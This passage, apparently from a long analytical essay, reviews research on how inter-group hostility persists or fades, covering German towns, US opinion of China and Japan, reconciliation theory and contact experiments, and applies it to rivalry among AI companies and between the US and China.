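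The effect is large for something so old, but it predicts poorly what happened in any single town. Of the 232 towns with a plague pogrom and good records for the 1920s, 213 had no pogrom in that decade. The contrast in the table's first row also depends heavily on one town, because only one of the 88 towns without a medieval pogrom had a pogrom in the 1920s, and a second would have halved the ratio between the two groups' rates.

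A split in a nationalist party suggests that these towns were not simply more right-wing. After right-wing extremists murdered Germany's Jewish foreign minister in 1922, the German National People's Party expelled some of its loudest antisemites, who formed a party with a similar programme but more radical antisemitism. In 1924 the original party's vote was about 2.7 percentage points lower in towns with a medieval pogrom, while the new party tended to do better there. The Communists' vote was about the same in towns with and without a medieval pogrom.

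The hatred also survived without much contact with Jews. Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so any competition with Jews in 1349 could not have continued throughout. Most of the towns were small, and few outsiders moved in. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that more than half of the towns' residents in 1920 had ancestors who lived there in 1350.

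Even so, the decay formula implies that the difference between more and less hostile towns must have faded very slowly to produce this finding. About 19 generations separate 1350 from 1920. If each kept 90% of the difference, the medieval difference would have had to exceed two standard deviations for 0.3 standard deviations to remain, which seems implausibly large. At 95%, a difference of 0.8 would have been enough. Either parents passed on their hatred with very little loss, or festivals, carvings and sermons kept renewing it.

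### Where the past stopped mattering

In some places, medieval pogroms predict little about twentieth-century antisemitism. The link was essentially zero in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a group of northern trading cities whose merchants needed to deal with outsiders. It was also weaker in southern towns more open to trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750.

The trading cities fit the idea that parents put less effort into teaching a prejudice that costs money. In the fast-growing cities, newcomers who had not learned the local hatred probably diluted it. Berlin, Hamburg and Cologne grew mainly because people moved there. Industry had no clear effect of its own once Voigtländer and Voth allowed for population growth.

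A city can remain hostile even after its past stops explaining its hostility. Among towns that had a medieval pogrom, Hanseatic cities were less antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s than the others, so their hostility seems to have faded. But southern trading towns were about as antisemitic as other towns, even though their medieval history had become a weaker predictor of their antisemitism. Newcomers and merchants there may have stopped passing on the old hatred, but people may then have picked up a new one from politicians and newspapers.

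Medieval antisemitism also does little to explain how Hitler came to power. Places that had pogroms in the Middle Ages voted more heavily for the Nazis in 1928, but the link had disappeared by 1933. By then the party had toned down its antisemitic propaganda and was attracting millions of people with other grievances.

### Mistrust that moves with people

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon looked for a similar legacy by combining a modern survey with records of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group. States captured most of the early victims in raids and wars. As the trade grew, people began to kidnap, trick and sell one another, including friends and relatives. Distrust would have been a sensible precaution, and the researchers suspected that families kept teaching it after the danger ended. Nunn and Wantchekon found that differences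 in trust within Africa today can be traced back to the slave trade.

Groups that already trusted each other less might have sold more people into slavery. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore estimated the slave trade's effect on trust using how far each person's ancestors had lived from the coast, since traders could reach coastal groups more easily. They also controlled for how far from the coast the person lives now. This method works only if the ancestors' distance affects trust today through the slave trade alone.

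Nunn and Wantchekon also studied people who no longer live where their ancestors did. Mistrust caused by bad courts or weak local government should depend on where people live now, while mistrust taught by families should stay with people when they move. They concluded that most of the effect comes from beliefs and values that people carry with them. They measured mistrust of people in general, including neighbours, so their results are weaker evidence about hostility towards a particular rival.

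### Can anyone tell these patterns from chance?

Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, thinks many such findings could be accidents of geography. Neighbouring places resemble one another in many ways. If medieval violence and Nazi voting both happened to be more common in one part of Germany, a simple comparison would show a correlation even if they had nothing to do with each other.

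Kelly examined 27 studies for this problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. In *Understanding Persistence*, he then ran simple checks on 25 studies and found that their effects typically shrank by more than half. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town two unrelated values, one "historical" and one "modern", with no pattern except that nearby towns had similar values. A standard test should find a false link between the two values about 5% of the time, but it found one 38% of the time when it ignored the similarity between nearby towns.

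Conley and Kelly then re-tested a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies, accounting better for geography. Only two remained significant at the usual 5% level. The German study's result on the Nazi vote had a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about 7% of the time. The link between the slave trade and trust in neighbours had a p-value of 0.58, so it would be unsurprising even if the slave trade had no effect.

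The German finding holds up much better under this test than the African one. Conley and Kelly did not re-test the other German measures, such as deportations. They stress that a weak result does not show that history had no effect. The slave trade followed geography, so a method that removes broad geographical patterns may also remove some of the real effect. In their view, the available data cannot settle the matter.

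In *Persistence*, a survey of the field, Voth answered that persistence is real and that researchers should now study how it works and when it breaks down. He has an interest in defending his own work, but he accepts that some studies may have misidentified causes or searched the data until something looked significant.

Other critics have challenged the German data directly. *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman* responds to their claim to have found "several econometric and historical errors". In *Persistence Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) answered another critic, Joseph Francis, by arguing that Francis made mistakes about language and history when he coded the records. These disputes matter because reclassifying a few towns could noticeably change the comparison of pogroms in the 1920s, though probably not the results for every other measure.

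### A memory that politicians revived

Hostility can also disappear from view for centuries and then return. Ottoman armies besieged Vienna in 1529 and 1683, and their troops pillaged some Austrian villages but not others. *Activated History* (Ochsner and Roesel, 2024) reports that people in the pillaged villages remembered the attacks well but showed no particular aversion to Muslims until the mid-2000s.

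In 2005 Heinz-Christian Strache became leader of Austria's main far-right party. Ochsner told the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that Strache began comparing Turkish and Muslim minorities to the armies that had besieged Vienna. Ochsner and Roesel found that far-right voting rose in the once-pillaged places compared with the others after these campaigns began, but not before. Anti-Muslim feeling also rose there.

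This comparison avoids some of Kelly's criticism, because a fixed difference between the villages cannot easily explain a gap that opened only after 2005. Something else could still have changed in the pillaged places at about that time. If Ochsner and Roesel are right, people there remembered the pillaging without hatred until a politician gave them a reason to connect the two. A survey in 2000 would have found little sign of hostility, and the decay formula would have implied that it had disappeared permanently.

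Politicians can also choose not to invoke such a memory. *Mobilizing Fear*, an essay from the American Academy in Berlin, argues that Germans used the "fear of the Turk" selectively, when it served a political aim. After the First World War, some German observers admired Turkey as a model for building a modern secular state, despite the earlier sieges of Vienna.

German antisemitism rose and fell in a similar way. Antisemitic parties won a significant share of the vote in the 1890s, had almost vanished by 1914, and returned in new forms after Germany's defeat in 1918. In 1914, election results would have badly misled anyone trying to judge whether the problem was over.

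### Attitudes that changed within a generation or two

Many attitudes change much faster than those in the German towns did. Voigtländer and Voth point out that attitudes to homosexuality, working women and sex before marriage have changed radically since the 1960s. Parents who grew up with the old views did not pass them on intact.

German reunification is a useful case because the institutions that had shaped East Germans' views of the state disappeared on a known date. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared East and West Germans in surveys from 1997 and 2002. East Germans were more likely to want the state to provide for people, especially if they were older and had lived longer under communism. But their views were moving towards West Germans', and the economists estimated that the gap would close in one to two generations.

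This was a preference about government, and hatred of a rival might fade more slowly. Still, the case suggests that what people learn from schools, media and daily life under a government can outlast it by decades without lasting for centuries.

Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tried to explain why some societies hold on to tradition more than others in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). Inherited habits are more useful when conditions change little from one generation to the next, because what worked for parents will probably work for their children. They measured how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from 500 to 1900, and found that people whose ancestors lived with more of this variation care less about tradition today.

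Their study links present attitudes to ancient weather, so Kelly's criticism of persistence research applies to it too. Conley and Kelly re-tested one of its results and found a p-value of 0.07, the same as for the German towns. The theory is plausible without that evidence, but it remains uncertain how much instability weakens tradition.

### How a belief that everyone repeats can collapse

Some beliefs seem secure until they collapse within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran attributes this to preference falsification, in which people hide what they really want because of social pressure. In the communist countries of Eastern Europe, people who disliked the government often kept quiet or praised it in public. Others took their silence for support and kept quiet too. When some people protested openly in 1989, many more discovered they were not alone, and governments that had lasted for decades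 fell within months.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the mechanism in 1978, using the example of a riot. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they will. The same reasoning applies to voicing an unpopular opinion at a company.

Suppose a company's 100 employees all say that a rival is untrustworthy, although each privately thinks it is fine. Each employee has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must admit this before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each number. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the employee with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 have admitted that they trust the rival.

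If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody else will after hearing only one colleague. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, and all 100 employees still privately trust the rival. Yet the first company has abandoned its hostile framing, while this one seems to have one eccentric and 99 people who agree with the framing.

If one more person in the second company spoke up without waiting for others, two employees would hear enough support to join in, and the rest would follow. This may be why a respected manager or a confidential survey can sometimes change the mood at a company without any new information about the rival.

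The example assumes that everyone can hear everyone else and that nobody suffers for speaking first. If the company fired the first speaker, other people's thresholds would probably rise. A collapse also requires hidden disagreement. If the employees sincerely thought the rival dishonest, removing the pressure would only let them say so more freely. Historians cannot easily check afterwards whether the disagreement existed, because once a belief becomes embarrassing, people who held it sincerely have good reason to say they always doubted it.

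Hostility can spread by the same process. A person who would never start a persecution might join one after seeing enough neighbours do so. According to one account, which historians dispute, Strasbourg's city council intended to protect the Jews during the plague until a mob led by the butchers' and tanners' guilds removed it from power. The next council arrested the Jews, who were burned to death.

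### A framing that is only about ten years old

None of these researchers studied AI developers, so applying their findings to AI requires inference. The distrust among leading American AI companies dates from about 2015, and American alarm about Chinese AI from about 2017, so hardly anyone in either rivalry can have learned this hostility from their parents. Most people who hold it adopted it as adults and are still working. It could easily last for the rest of their careers, but the evidence from the German towns gives little reason to expect it to last for centuries.

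In an organisation, the equivalent of a generation is the time it takes for most of the staff to change. If that takes four years and each new group keeps half of the previous group's hostility, the hostility halves in four years. If each group keeps 90%, halving takes about 26 years. Nobody has measured how much hostility each new group keeps at an AI company.

New staff may dilute hostility between AI companies less than migrants diluted antisemitism in Germany's growing cities. Some engineers choose Anthropic because they already think it more responsible than OpenAI, whereas the migrants presumably did not choose Cologne or Berlin because of its attitude toward Jews. People who have worked happily at both companies would probably weaken the hostility more than new graduates who chose one because they already favored it.

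Organisations can also keep adding hostility, as the schools and newspapers did in the earlier example. As long as a hostile description of China helps companies win contracts or resist regulation, they have a reason to repeat it to each new group of officials. This suggests that the framing would last while it was useful and then fade fairly quickly, though judging by the East German surveys, it could take decades to fade among the people who had lived with it longest.

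Giuliano and Nunn's theory suggests that hostile beliefs among AI developers will be shorter-lived. The best model may change several times a year, so a judgement from 2020 about who can be trusted should soon seem out of date. However, Altman, Amodei and Musk took part in the original quarrels and still run the companies, so their judgements come from personal memory rather than tradition.

Competition over AI may also have revived some older hostility between the US and China, much as Strache revived the memory of the sieges of Vienna, since people in both countries describe the rivalry in Cold War terms. If so, several years with little open hostility would not show that it had gone, because people would still know the story and a later politician could use it again.

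In the threshold model, hostility can end much faster, but only if many people privately doubt what they say in public. There is some sign of this in Washington, where one China specialist called it an open secret that mentioning China gets things done. The reverse may be true among the companies, since Amodei's reported private remarks about OpenAI were harsher than his essays. If executives there are hiding hostility behind polite statements, more candour would make relations worse. Confidential surveys could show whether private opinions are milder or harsher than public ones, but as Granovetter's example shows, even a perfect survey would not reveal whether anyone will follow the first person to speak out.

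## When has hostility between countries fallen quickly?

Hostility between countries can fall a long way within one generation and return within months. Gallup found that 5% of Americans had a favourable opinion of China in 1967. The figure was 72% by February 1989 and 34% six months later.

Rivals who are still competing have little hope of seeing each other differently if competition always has to ease before opinions improve, but they have more if leaders or the public can change first. Four cases are dated well enough to compare, although the polls measure something milder than hostile framing. In March 1999, for example, 59% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China, but only 10% called it an enemy.

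### America's opening to China, and the relapse

China and the Soviet Union had been allies, but in 1969 their troops fought along the border. China now had more to fear from Moscow than from Washington, while the United States wanted help against the Soviet Union and a way out of Vietnam. President Richard Nixon, who had built his career on anti-communism, eased some trade and travel restrictions that year. He sent his adviser Henry Kissinger to Beijing in secret in 1971 and went himself in February 1972. Kafura, who directs opinion research at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, argues that the opening took more than Nixon's own vision and boldness, since he could build on earlier Chinese signals, favourable geopolitics and a supportive American public.

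But only 20% of Americans viewed China favourably in 1976, and only 30% did in February 1979, a month after the two governments established full diplomatic relations. Nixon needed the public to support only talks with China, and people can support talking to a government they dislike. Policy changed at least seven years before most Americans had a good opinion of China.

The figures then vary widely, from 64% in September 1979 to 42% in January 1980 and 65% in 1987. It seems unlikely that so many people changed their minds twice within a year. Gallup's current list of results leaves out several early readings, including those for 1967 and January 1980, so those readings may have come from a different kind of question. The general direction is clearer than any single figure, with opinion improving during the 1980s as China reformed its economy and opened up to foreigners.

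In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and within two months the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of China had halved. The two countries were still competing over much the same things. Americans were reacting to how China's government had treated its own citizens, which was a good reason to think worse of it but weaker evidence of how it would treat the United States.

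Opinion recovered far more slowly than it had collapsed. One poll found 53% favourable in November 1993, but only 40% three months later and 34% in March 1999. Gallup did not record 50% again until 2017. The Soviet threat that had brought the two governments together was also disappearing, which left American leaders with less reason to defend the relationship.

Nixon's opening to China produced institutions that lasted even after much of the American public's goodwill had gone. The United States suspended arms sales and high-level contacts with China in 1989, but it kept its embassy there and trade kept growing. Ten years later, Americans were almost evenly divided over whether President Clinton had gone too far to maintain good relations with China.

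### Germany and Japan after their defeat

Wartime pollsters came close to measuring enemy images when they asked Americans whether a given people always wanted war, were too easily led into it, or disliked it. Ptak (2011), a bookseller who reproduces some of the results, reports that the share who thought the Japanese always wanted war rose from 48% in February 1942 to 62% in June 1943, while the share who thought this of the Germans stayed at about 22%.

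In May 1946, nine months after Japan surrendered, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) put a similar question to 2,589 adults. Only 35% now said the Japanese would always want war, while 39% said powerful leaders led them into it too easily. Frog in Well's *1946 Survey Question about the Character of the Japanese People* (2006) gives the full wording and results. NORC also reported that opinion had "more than reversed itself" on rebuilding Japan's peacetime industries.

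In this case the competition ended completely before the hostility fell. Japan had no armed forces left and an American general was running the country, so Americans risked little by thinking better of the Japanese. Blaming the leaders also let Americans stay angry about the war without believing that Japan's 70 million people were warlike by nature.

Americans took longer to feel friendly towards Japan. In polls collected in the Los Angeles Times' *A Sunday in December*, 34% of Americans felt friendly or favourable towards Japan in 1949, 51% in 1951 and 87% in 1985. Watanabe (1990), in *Long Term Trend in the Americans' Attitude Toward Japan and the Japanese*, also found a gradual rise over thirty years. By the late 1940s the United States wanted both Japan and West Germany as allies against the Soviet Union, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Japan's conduct and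 how much from having a new common enemy.

Americans had less hostility to overcome toward the Germans than toward the Japanese. When asked in 1944 which country the United States could get along with better after the war, 74% chose Germany and 4% chose Japan. Pearl Harbor explains some of this gap, and racism very probably explains some of the rest. Germany's conduct does not explain it.

Americans grew friendlier towards the Japanese without forgetting Pearl Harbor. According to Gallup (2016), the share who felt friendly towards them rose from 43% in 1991 to 64% in 2016, while the share who could say what had happened at Pearl Harbor barely changed, from 72% to 73%.

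### The fear of Japanese industry

By 1989 Japan was America's ally, but many Americans also saw it as their country's most worrying competitor. Japanese companies bought Columbia Pictures and a controlling stake in the owner of Rockefeller Center that year. In a Harris poll, 68% of Americans named Japan's economy as the bigger threat to their country's future, and 22% named the Soviet military (*U.S. Fears Japanese Economic Peril More Than Soviets*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). At the time, 63% thought Japan traded unfairly (Pew Research Center, 2013).

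Yet Gallup (2021) reports that 69% of Americans had a favourable opinion of Japan in 1989. Many people must have liked the country while resenting its trade practices. Holding both views became harder during the next recession. In November 1991, when 77% called Japan an economic threat, only 48% still viewed it favourably.

The historian M. J. Heale, in *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009), blames the alarm about Japan on President Reagan's economic policies, partisan politics, a media war and the end of the Cold War, as well as competition from Japanese factories. Better-informed people seem to have been calmer. A 1989 survey published by Pew Research Center found American opinion leaders did not see Japan as the world's leading power and did not share the public's "nationalistic and xenophobic tendencies". Even among the public, the Los Angeles Times' *Public's Views of Japan Mixed, Contradictory*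 (1992) found that seven in ten saw Japan as a threat, but half thought Americans were unfairly blaming it for a crisis of their own making.

Japanese share prices began to collapse in 1990, and the economy stalled soon afterwards. American opinion of Japan did not improve for several years. About half of Americans viewed Japan favourably from 1991 to 1995, and in 1995, 61% approved of Clinton's decision to impose import duties in a trade dispute. Late that year, a joint poll by Gallup and the Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, recorded the second-lowest share of Americans who called relations good since the survey began in 1978. Favourable opinion jumped to 65% in 1996. In 2015, Pew Research Center wrote that the animosity had "all but vanished".

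Hostility thus outlasted the Japanese boom by about five years, the clearest sign of persistence in these four histories. Some of the delay was reasonable, because Japan's car and electronics companies were still formidable after its share prices fell. Gallup links the recovery in opinion to Americans' renewed confidence in their own economy, and Clinton began working to strengthen the alliance in the same year that opinion jumped. The polls don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

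### Did the fear move from Japan to Chinese AI?

"Yellow Peril" is an old name for the Western fear of Asian peoples. Heale uses the phrase for the Japan scare, and McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, uses it for talk of an AI arms race with China. She connects such talk to anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a "clash of civilizations". An essay published by the AI Now Institute makes a similar case against the National Security Commission on AI's report. The essay calls concern about Chinese surveillance "urgent and necessary", but objects that the commission treats conflict between two civilisations as inevitable and just.

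If they are right, the fear of Japan did not entirely disappear in the 1990s. People stopped applying it to Japan but could still turn it against another Asian competitor, much as Austrian politicians could still draw on the memory of the Ottoman sieges in 2005.

But similar complaints do not prove a common origin. Americans panicked about Soviet science after the Sputnik satellite was launched in 1957, and race had little to do with it. Any country that closes a technological gap quickly is likely to be accused of copying and cheating, sometimes correctly. Researchers could test McInerney's argument by describing the same AI programme to different people as Chinese, Japanese or Russian, then asking how threatening it seemed.

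Two comparisons of American opinion also give no sign that the public automatically turned the full force of its old alarm about Japan on China. Michael Dimock of Pew told the San Diego broadcaster KPBS (2011) that Americans had once held a much darker view of Japan than they then held of China, which had just become the world's second-largest economy. Gallup's favourability ratings show less of a contrast, with 48% for Japan in late 1991 and 47% for China in early 2011.

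Responsible Statecraft's *Remember when Japan was going to take over the world?* suggests that the rivalry with China may fade as Chinese growth slows, in the same way that alarm about Japan faded. But Japan depended on American forces for its defence throughout the scare. China has nuclear weapons aimed at the United States and a claim to Taiwan, and slower growth would not remove either.

### China and Japan

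Japan invaded China in the 1930s and killed millions of people there. At least in public, Chinese anger at Japan was low in the 1950s and grew afterward, which suggests that hostility does not always fade with time after a conflict.

Japan and China established diplomatic relations in September 1972, a few months after Nixon's visit to Beijing, and China gave up its claim to war reparations. Both governments feared the Soviet Union. By around 1980, most Japanese told government pollsters they felt friendly towards China.

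In *The Search for Reconciliation* (2009), which compares China and Japan with Poland and Germany, the political scientist Yinan He argues that leaders promote versions of the past that serve their own purposes. When Beijing wanted better relations with Tokyo, it blamed the war on a small group of Japanese militarists and emphasised communist heroism. From the early 1980s, as faith in communism weakened, the party made more use of patriotic history, and Japanese atrocities became central to it. After Tiananmen, a patriotic education campaign taught this version in schools and museums. Japanese politicians helped keep the quarrel going through disputes over how textbooks described the invasion, and by visiting a Tokyo shrine that honours convicted war criminals among the country's war dead.

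Japanese opinion worsened as well. The Japan Times (2022) reported a government survey in which around 85% of respondents described ties with China as "not good" or "not so good". The question measures how well people think the two governments are getting on, so someone could answer that way without disliking Chinese people.

Schooling is not the only possible explanation. The underlying competition also got worse, as the Soviet threat disappeared, China's armed forces grew, and the two countries quarrelled over islands in the East China Sea. Chinese people may also have been angry all along. In the 1970s they could hardly have contradicted an official friendship, and nobody was running independent polls of what they privately thought. Comparing people who left school just before and just after the curriculum changed would help show how much schooling mattered, since both groups lived through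 the same disputes as adults.

Americans remember Pearl Harbor about as well as they ever did, so remembering a war does not by itself sustain hostility. Chinese and American leaders used the memory of war with Japan differently. American leaders wanted Japan as an ally and had no reason to revive that memory.

### Which changed first?

The table collects the main poll results. The questions differ, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

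| What people said | Results over time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Americans: favourable to China | 5% (1967), 20% (1976), 30% (Feb 1979), 64% (Sep 1979), 42% (1980), 43% (1983), 38% (1985), 65% (1987), 72% (Feb 1989), 34% (Aug 1989), 34% (Mar 1999), 45% (2001), 50% (2017) | Gallup; Gallup |
| Americans: the Japanese always want war | 48% (1942), 62% (1943), 35% (1946) | Ptak; Frog in a Well |
| Americans: the Germans always want war | About 22% (1942–43) | Ptak |
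| Americans: friendly or favourable to Japan | 34% (1949), 51% (1951), 87% (1985), 75% (1990), 62% (1991) | Los Angeles Times |
| Americans: favourable to Japan (Gallup's later question) | 69% (1989), 48% (Nov 1991), 65% (1996), 69% (1999), 84% (2021) | Gallup |
| Americans: Japan is an economic threat | 77% (1991), 24% (2016) | Gallup |
| Americans: Japan trades unfairly | 63% (1989), 24% (2015) | Pew Research Center |
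| Japanese: ties with China are not good | About 85% (published 2022) | The Japan Times |

Setting these beside the political events gives a rough order for each history.

| Case | Underlying competition | Leaders' language and policy | Public opinion | First to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opening to China | Soviet–Chinese fighting, 1969 | Overtures from 1969, visit in 1972 | Mostly favourable by the late 1980s | Competition |
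| US relapse over China | Little change in mid-1989 | Condemnation and sanctions, June 1989 | Collapsed by August 1989 | Neither; both reacted to the killings |
| Germany and Japan after the war | Ended in 1945 | From occupation to alliance, 1945 to the 1950s | Less hostile to Japan by 1946, friendly by 1951 | Competition |
| Fear of Japanese industry | Eased from the early 1990s | Clinton's effort of 1996 | Recovered in 1996 | Competition |
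| China and Japan | Shared Soviet threat until the late 1980s | Harsher Chinese line on the war from the early 1980s | Japanese views worsened after the 1980s | Probably leaders' language |

In all three cases where relations improved, the competition changed before public opinion did. Leaders could move quickly once their interests changed, as Nixon did in about three years. If Yinan He's account is right, leaders could also make hostility worse while the two countries still had a common enemy.

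### Kupchan's four stages

In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), the political scientist Charles Kupchan gives a general account of how rivals reconcile. In his account, a country that faces more threats than it can handle tries to befriend one of its adversaries by making a concession that leaves it exposed, such as withdrawing troops from a disputed border. The adversary has to decide what the concession reveals about the country's intentions. If it makes a concession in return, each side begins to hope that the other can be a partner.

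In the second stage, restraint becomes routine. Each side expects the other to return its concessions, and starts to judge the other's motives in general rather than gesture by gesture. Officials, companies and ordinary citizens then deal with one another more, and the two societies come to trust each other's political character. In the final stage, leaders and publics tell a new story about the relationship, in which war is hardly imaginable.

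Kupchan finds that the stronger country usually makes the first concession, partly because betrayal would hurt it less and partly because its concession looks voluntary. He also finds that leaders tend to keep the public out of the first two stages, and that trade brings countries together only after a political opening. Karl Deutsch, who pioneered this field in the 1950s, thought instead that trade, travel and communication built the community in the first place.

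America's opening to China fits the early stages well. Washington had too many enemies, the diplomacy was secret, and public affection came much later. But it is not clear that the stronger side moved first, because Kafura mentions earlier signals from Beijing. Trade, tourism and student exchanges grew during the 1980s, but Americans lost trust in China's political character after seeing tanks in Beijing in 1989. Kupchan warns that alliances against a common threat usually dissolve before they become a lasting peace, and the United States and China were never formally allied.

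He leaves out America's reconciliation with Germany and Japan because he considers peace made through defeat and occupation "artificial". Those cases also followed a different order. By May 1946 many Americans already had a new story about the Japanese, before the two countries had exchanged any concessions as equals.

The United States and Japan traded heavily with each other in the 1980s and argued over that trade, which supports his view over Deutsch's. But they were already allies, so their disputes can't be used to test how a reconciliation starts.

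China and Japan are the hardest case for Kupchan's sequence to explain. They had an opening in 1972, China made a large concession over reparations, and decades of trade and Japanese loans followed, yet their accounts of the war moved further apart. Kupchan accepts that some countries stop partway through the sequence. It therefore describes successful reconciliations well but is poor at predicting them, because any failure can be counted as a case that stopped early.

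Hostility can also last a very long time before it begins to fall. Kupchan notes that Brazil and Argentina last fought each other in the 1820s but remained suspicious and hostile until the 1980s.

### Does it take a hawk?

Americans often say that only Nixon could go to China. A hawk, a leader known for toughness towards rivals, can supposedly make peace without looking weak, while a dove who did the same would seem naive. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested this in survey experiments that varied a leader's reputation but kept the peace overture the same. It found that hawks are in a better position at home to begin a reconciliation.

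Hawks had an advantage among survey respondents for two reasons. Respondents had more confidence in a reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a hawk who reached out as a moderate. The hawk kept this advantage whether the overture succeeded or failed. This matters for any leader who is afraid to go first, although respondents reading about an imaginary president have much less at stake than voters watching a real one.

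The rival also has to respond. A later paper by Mattes and Weeks, *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (2022), argues that hawks may face a disadvantage abroad that could cancel out their advantage at home. The foreign public has heard the hawk's threats too, and may suspect a trick. In 2026, Dario Amodei's support for export controls may have made his call for coordination with Beijing easier for Americans to accept but harder for Chinese officials to trust.

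History alone could not settle the question, because doves who know that voters will punish them for a failed overture may make one only when they expect the rival to accept. Doves would then succeed often, but their success rate would not show how rivals react to them. Results for voters may also not apply to rulers who never face an election, such as Mao, who did not have to defend Nixon's visit in a campaign. For that reason, Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, considers regime type as well as whether leaders are hawks or doves.

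### The reversals that nobody remembers

Historians write more about Nixon's visit to China than about failed overtures. Suppose leaders make 100 attempts at reconciliation and 10 succeed. If historians write about 9 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, a reader will find 18 cases and conclude that half of all attempts succeed, when the true rate is one in ten.

Kupchan's book is better than most in this respect because it includes failed attempts. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch* notice, it covers 20 cases since the thirteenth century. But it can only include cases that someone noticed and recorded, and Kupchan calls zones of lasting peace uncommon.

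The choice of starting date creates a similar problem. Only 5% of Americans viewed China favorably in 1967, so opinion could hardly have fallen further, and the wartime polls on Japan were also taken when opinion was near its worst. People tend to study reversals by looking for a very low point followed by a high one, which makes large, rapid improvements look more common than they are.

The three improvements also began in circumstances that nobody could sensibly recommend. Japan lost a war in which atomic bombs destroyed two of its cities. Decades later its economy stalled, which calmed Americans but hurt the Japanese. Nixon and Mao already had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, which brought them together. These well-known cases therefore offer limited guidance to leaders who want to reduce hostility towards a rival that is undefeated, still growing and not threatened by the same enemy.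 The peaceful end of the Cold War may be a better guide, because one of the competitors changed course without a military defeat.

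## What have experiments shown about reducing hostility?

Researchers have found several ways to make groups less hostile in experiments, but most of the effects are modest, and researchers have rarely checked whether they last more than a few weeks. Experimenters can test what reduces hostility by changing one thing for some people and not for others, then comparing the results. Historians struggle to isolate causes this way because when countries reconcile, their interests, their leaders' language and public opinion often change within a few years of one another.

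### Three weeks at a summer camp

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys came from similar homes and did not know one another. The researchers, posing as camp staff, divided them into two groups and kept the groups apart for about a week. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other games, with prizes only for the winning group.

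Within days the boys were burning flags and raiding cabins. Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that they formed derogatory stereotypes of the other group and avoided it even during pleasant activities.

The boys' hostility outlasted the tournament, even though they had nothing left to compete for. When the researchers brought the groups together for meals, the boys threw food at each other. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. Both groups had to search for a fault in the camp's water supply. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, they also worked together to start a truck and pooled their money to watch *Treasure Island*. Sherif called these shared aims superordinate goals.

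Hostility fell gradually over several of these tasks. The share of Eagles among the friends the Rattlers named rose from about 6% to 36%, and the share of Rattlers among the friends the Eagles named rose from about 8% to 23%. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954), in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, had planned the study in stages, so they could see that contact alone had failed before the shared goals succeeded. But the study ended when the boys went home, so it doesn't show how long the friendliness lasted.

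The psychologist Roger Brown called the Robbers Cave study "the most successful field experiment ever conducted on intergroup conflict" (quoted in Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*). But Sherif's team studied only one pair of groups. They had no comparison pair that finished a tournament and then did nothing together, so the hostility might have worn off without the shared tasks.

The year before, at Middle Grove in New York State, Sherif had tried and failed to turn two groups of boys against each other. He had let the boys make friends before he divided them. Gina Perry describes in *The Lost Boys* (2018) how the staff secretly damaged the boys' belongings, hoping that each group would blame the other. The boys talked it over, began to suspect the adults and stayed on good terms, and Sherif stopped the study. In 1983 Tyerman and Spencer reported a similar result from an English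 sea scout camp. The scouts already knew one another, and competing in separate patrols produced little of the hostility Sherif had seen in Oklahoma.

So competition does not always make groups hostile, particularly if their members already know one another. This is only mildly encouraging for AI companies. Many of their researchers know each other from university or earlier jobs, but Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's leaders well and still fell out with them.

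Another difference is that the adults at Robbers Cave ended the tournament before they introduced the shared tasks, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to cooperate on safety while still competing. The adults could also make sure that the tasks succeeded. In a laboratory study published in 1977, Worchel, Andreoli and Folger found that groups with a history of competition liked each other less after a joint effort that failed. If two AI companies agreed to slow down and the agreement collapsed, they might become more hostile than before.

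Sherif used an easier method in his first camp study, in 1949, when he reduced hostility by giving the boys a common enemy, a team from outside the camp. He avoided this method at Robbers Cave because it unites some groups only by setting them against others, which can lead to a bigger conflict. American AI companies would be using the same method if they made peace with each other to beat China.

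### Football teams in Iraq

Other studies of contact between groups have generally found better results than Sherif did in the dining hall. In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of −0.21, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in prejudice. Most of the studies were not experiments, so some of the link may exist because tolerant people seek out more contact.

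Paluck, Green and Green were much stricter in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), including only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. They found just 27. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical participant was less prejudiced afterwards than about 65% of people who had no contact. But the more precise studies tended to find smaller effects, and none of the 27 tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, a group that includes nearly everyone who runs an AI company or a government department.

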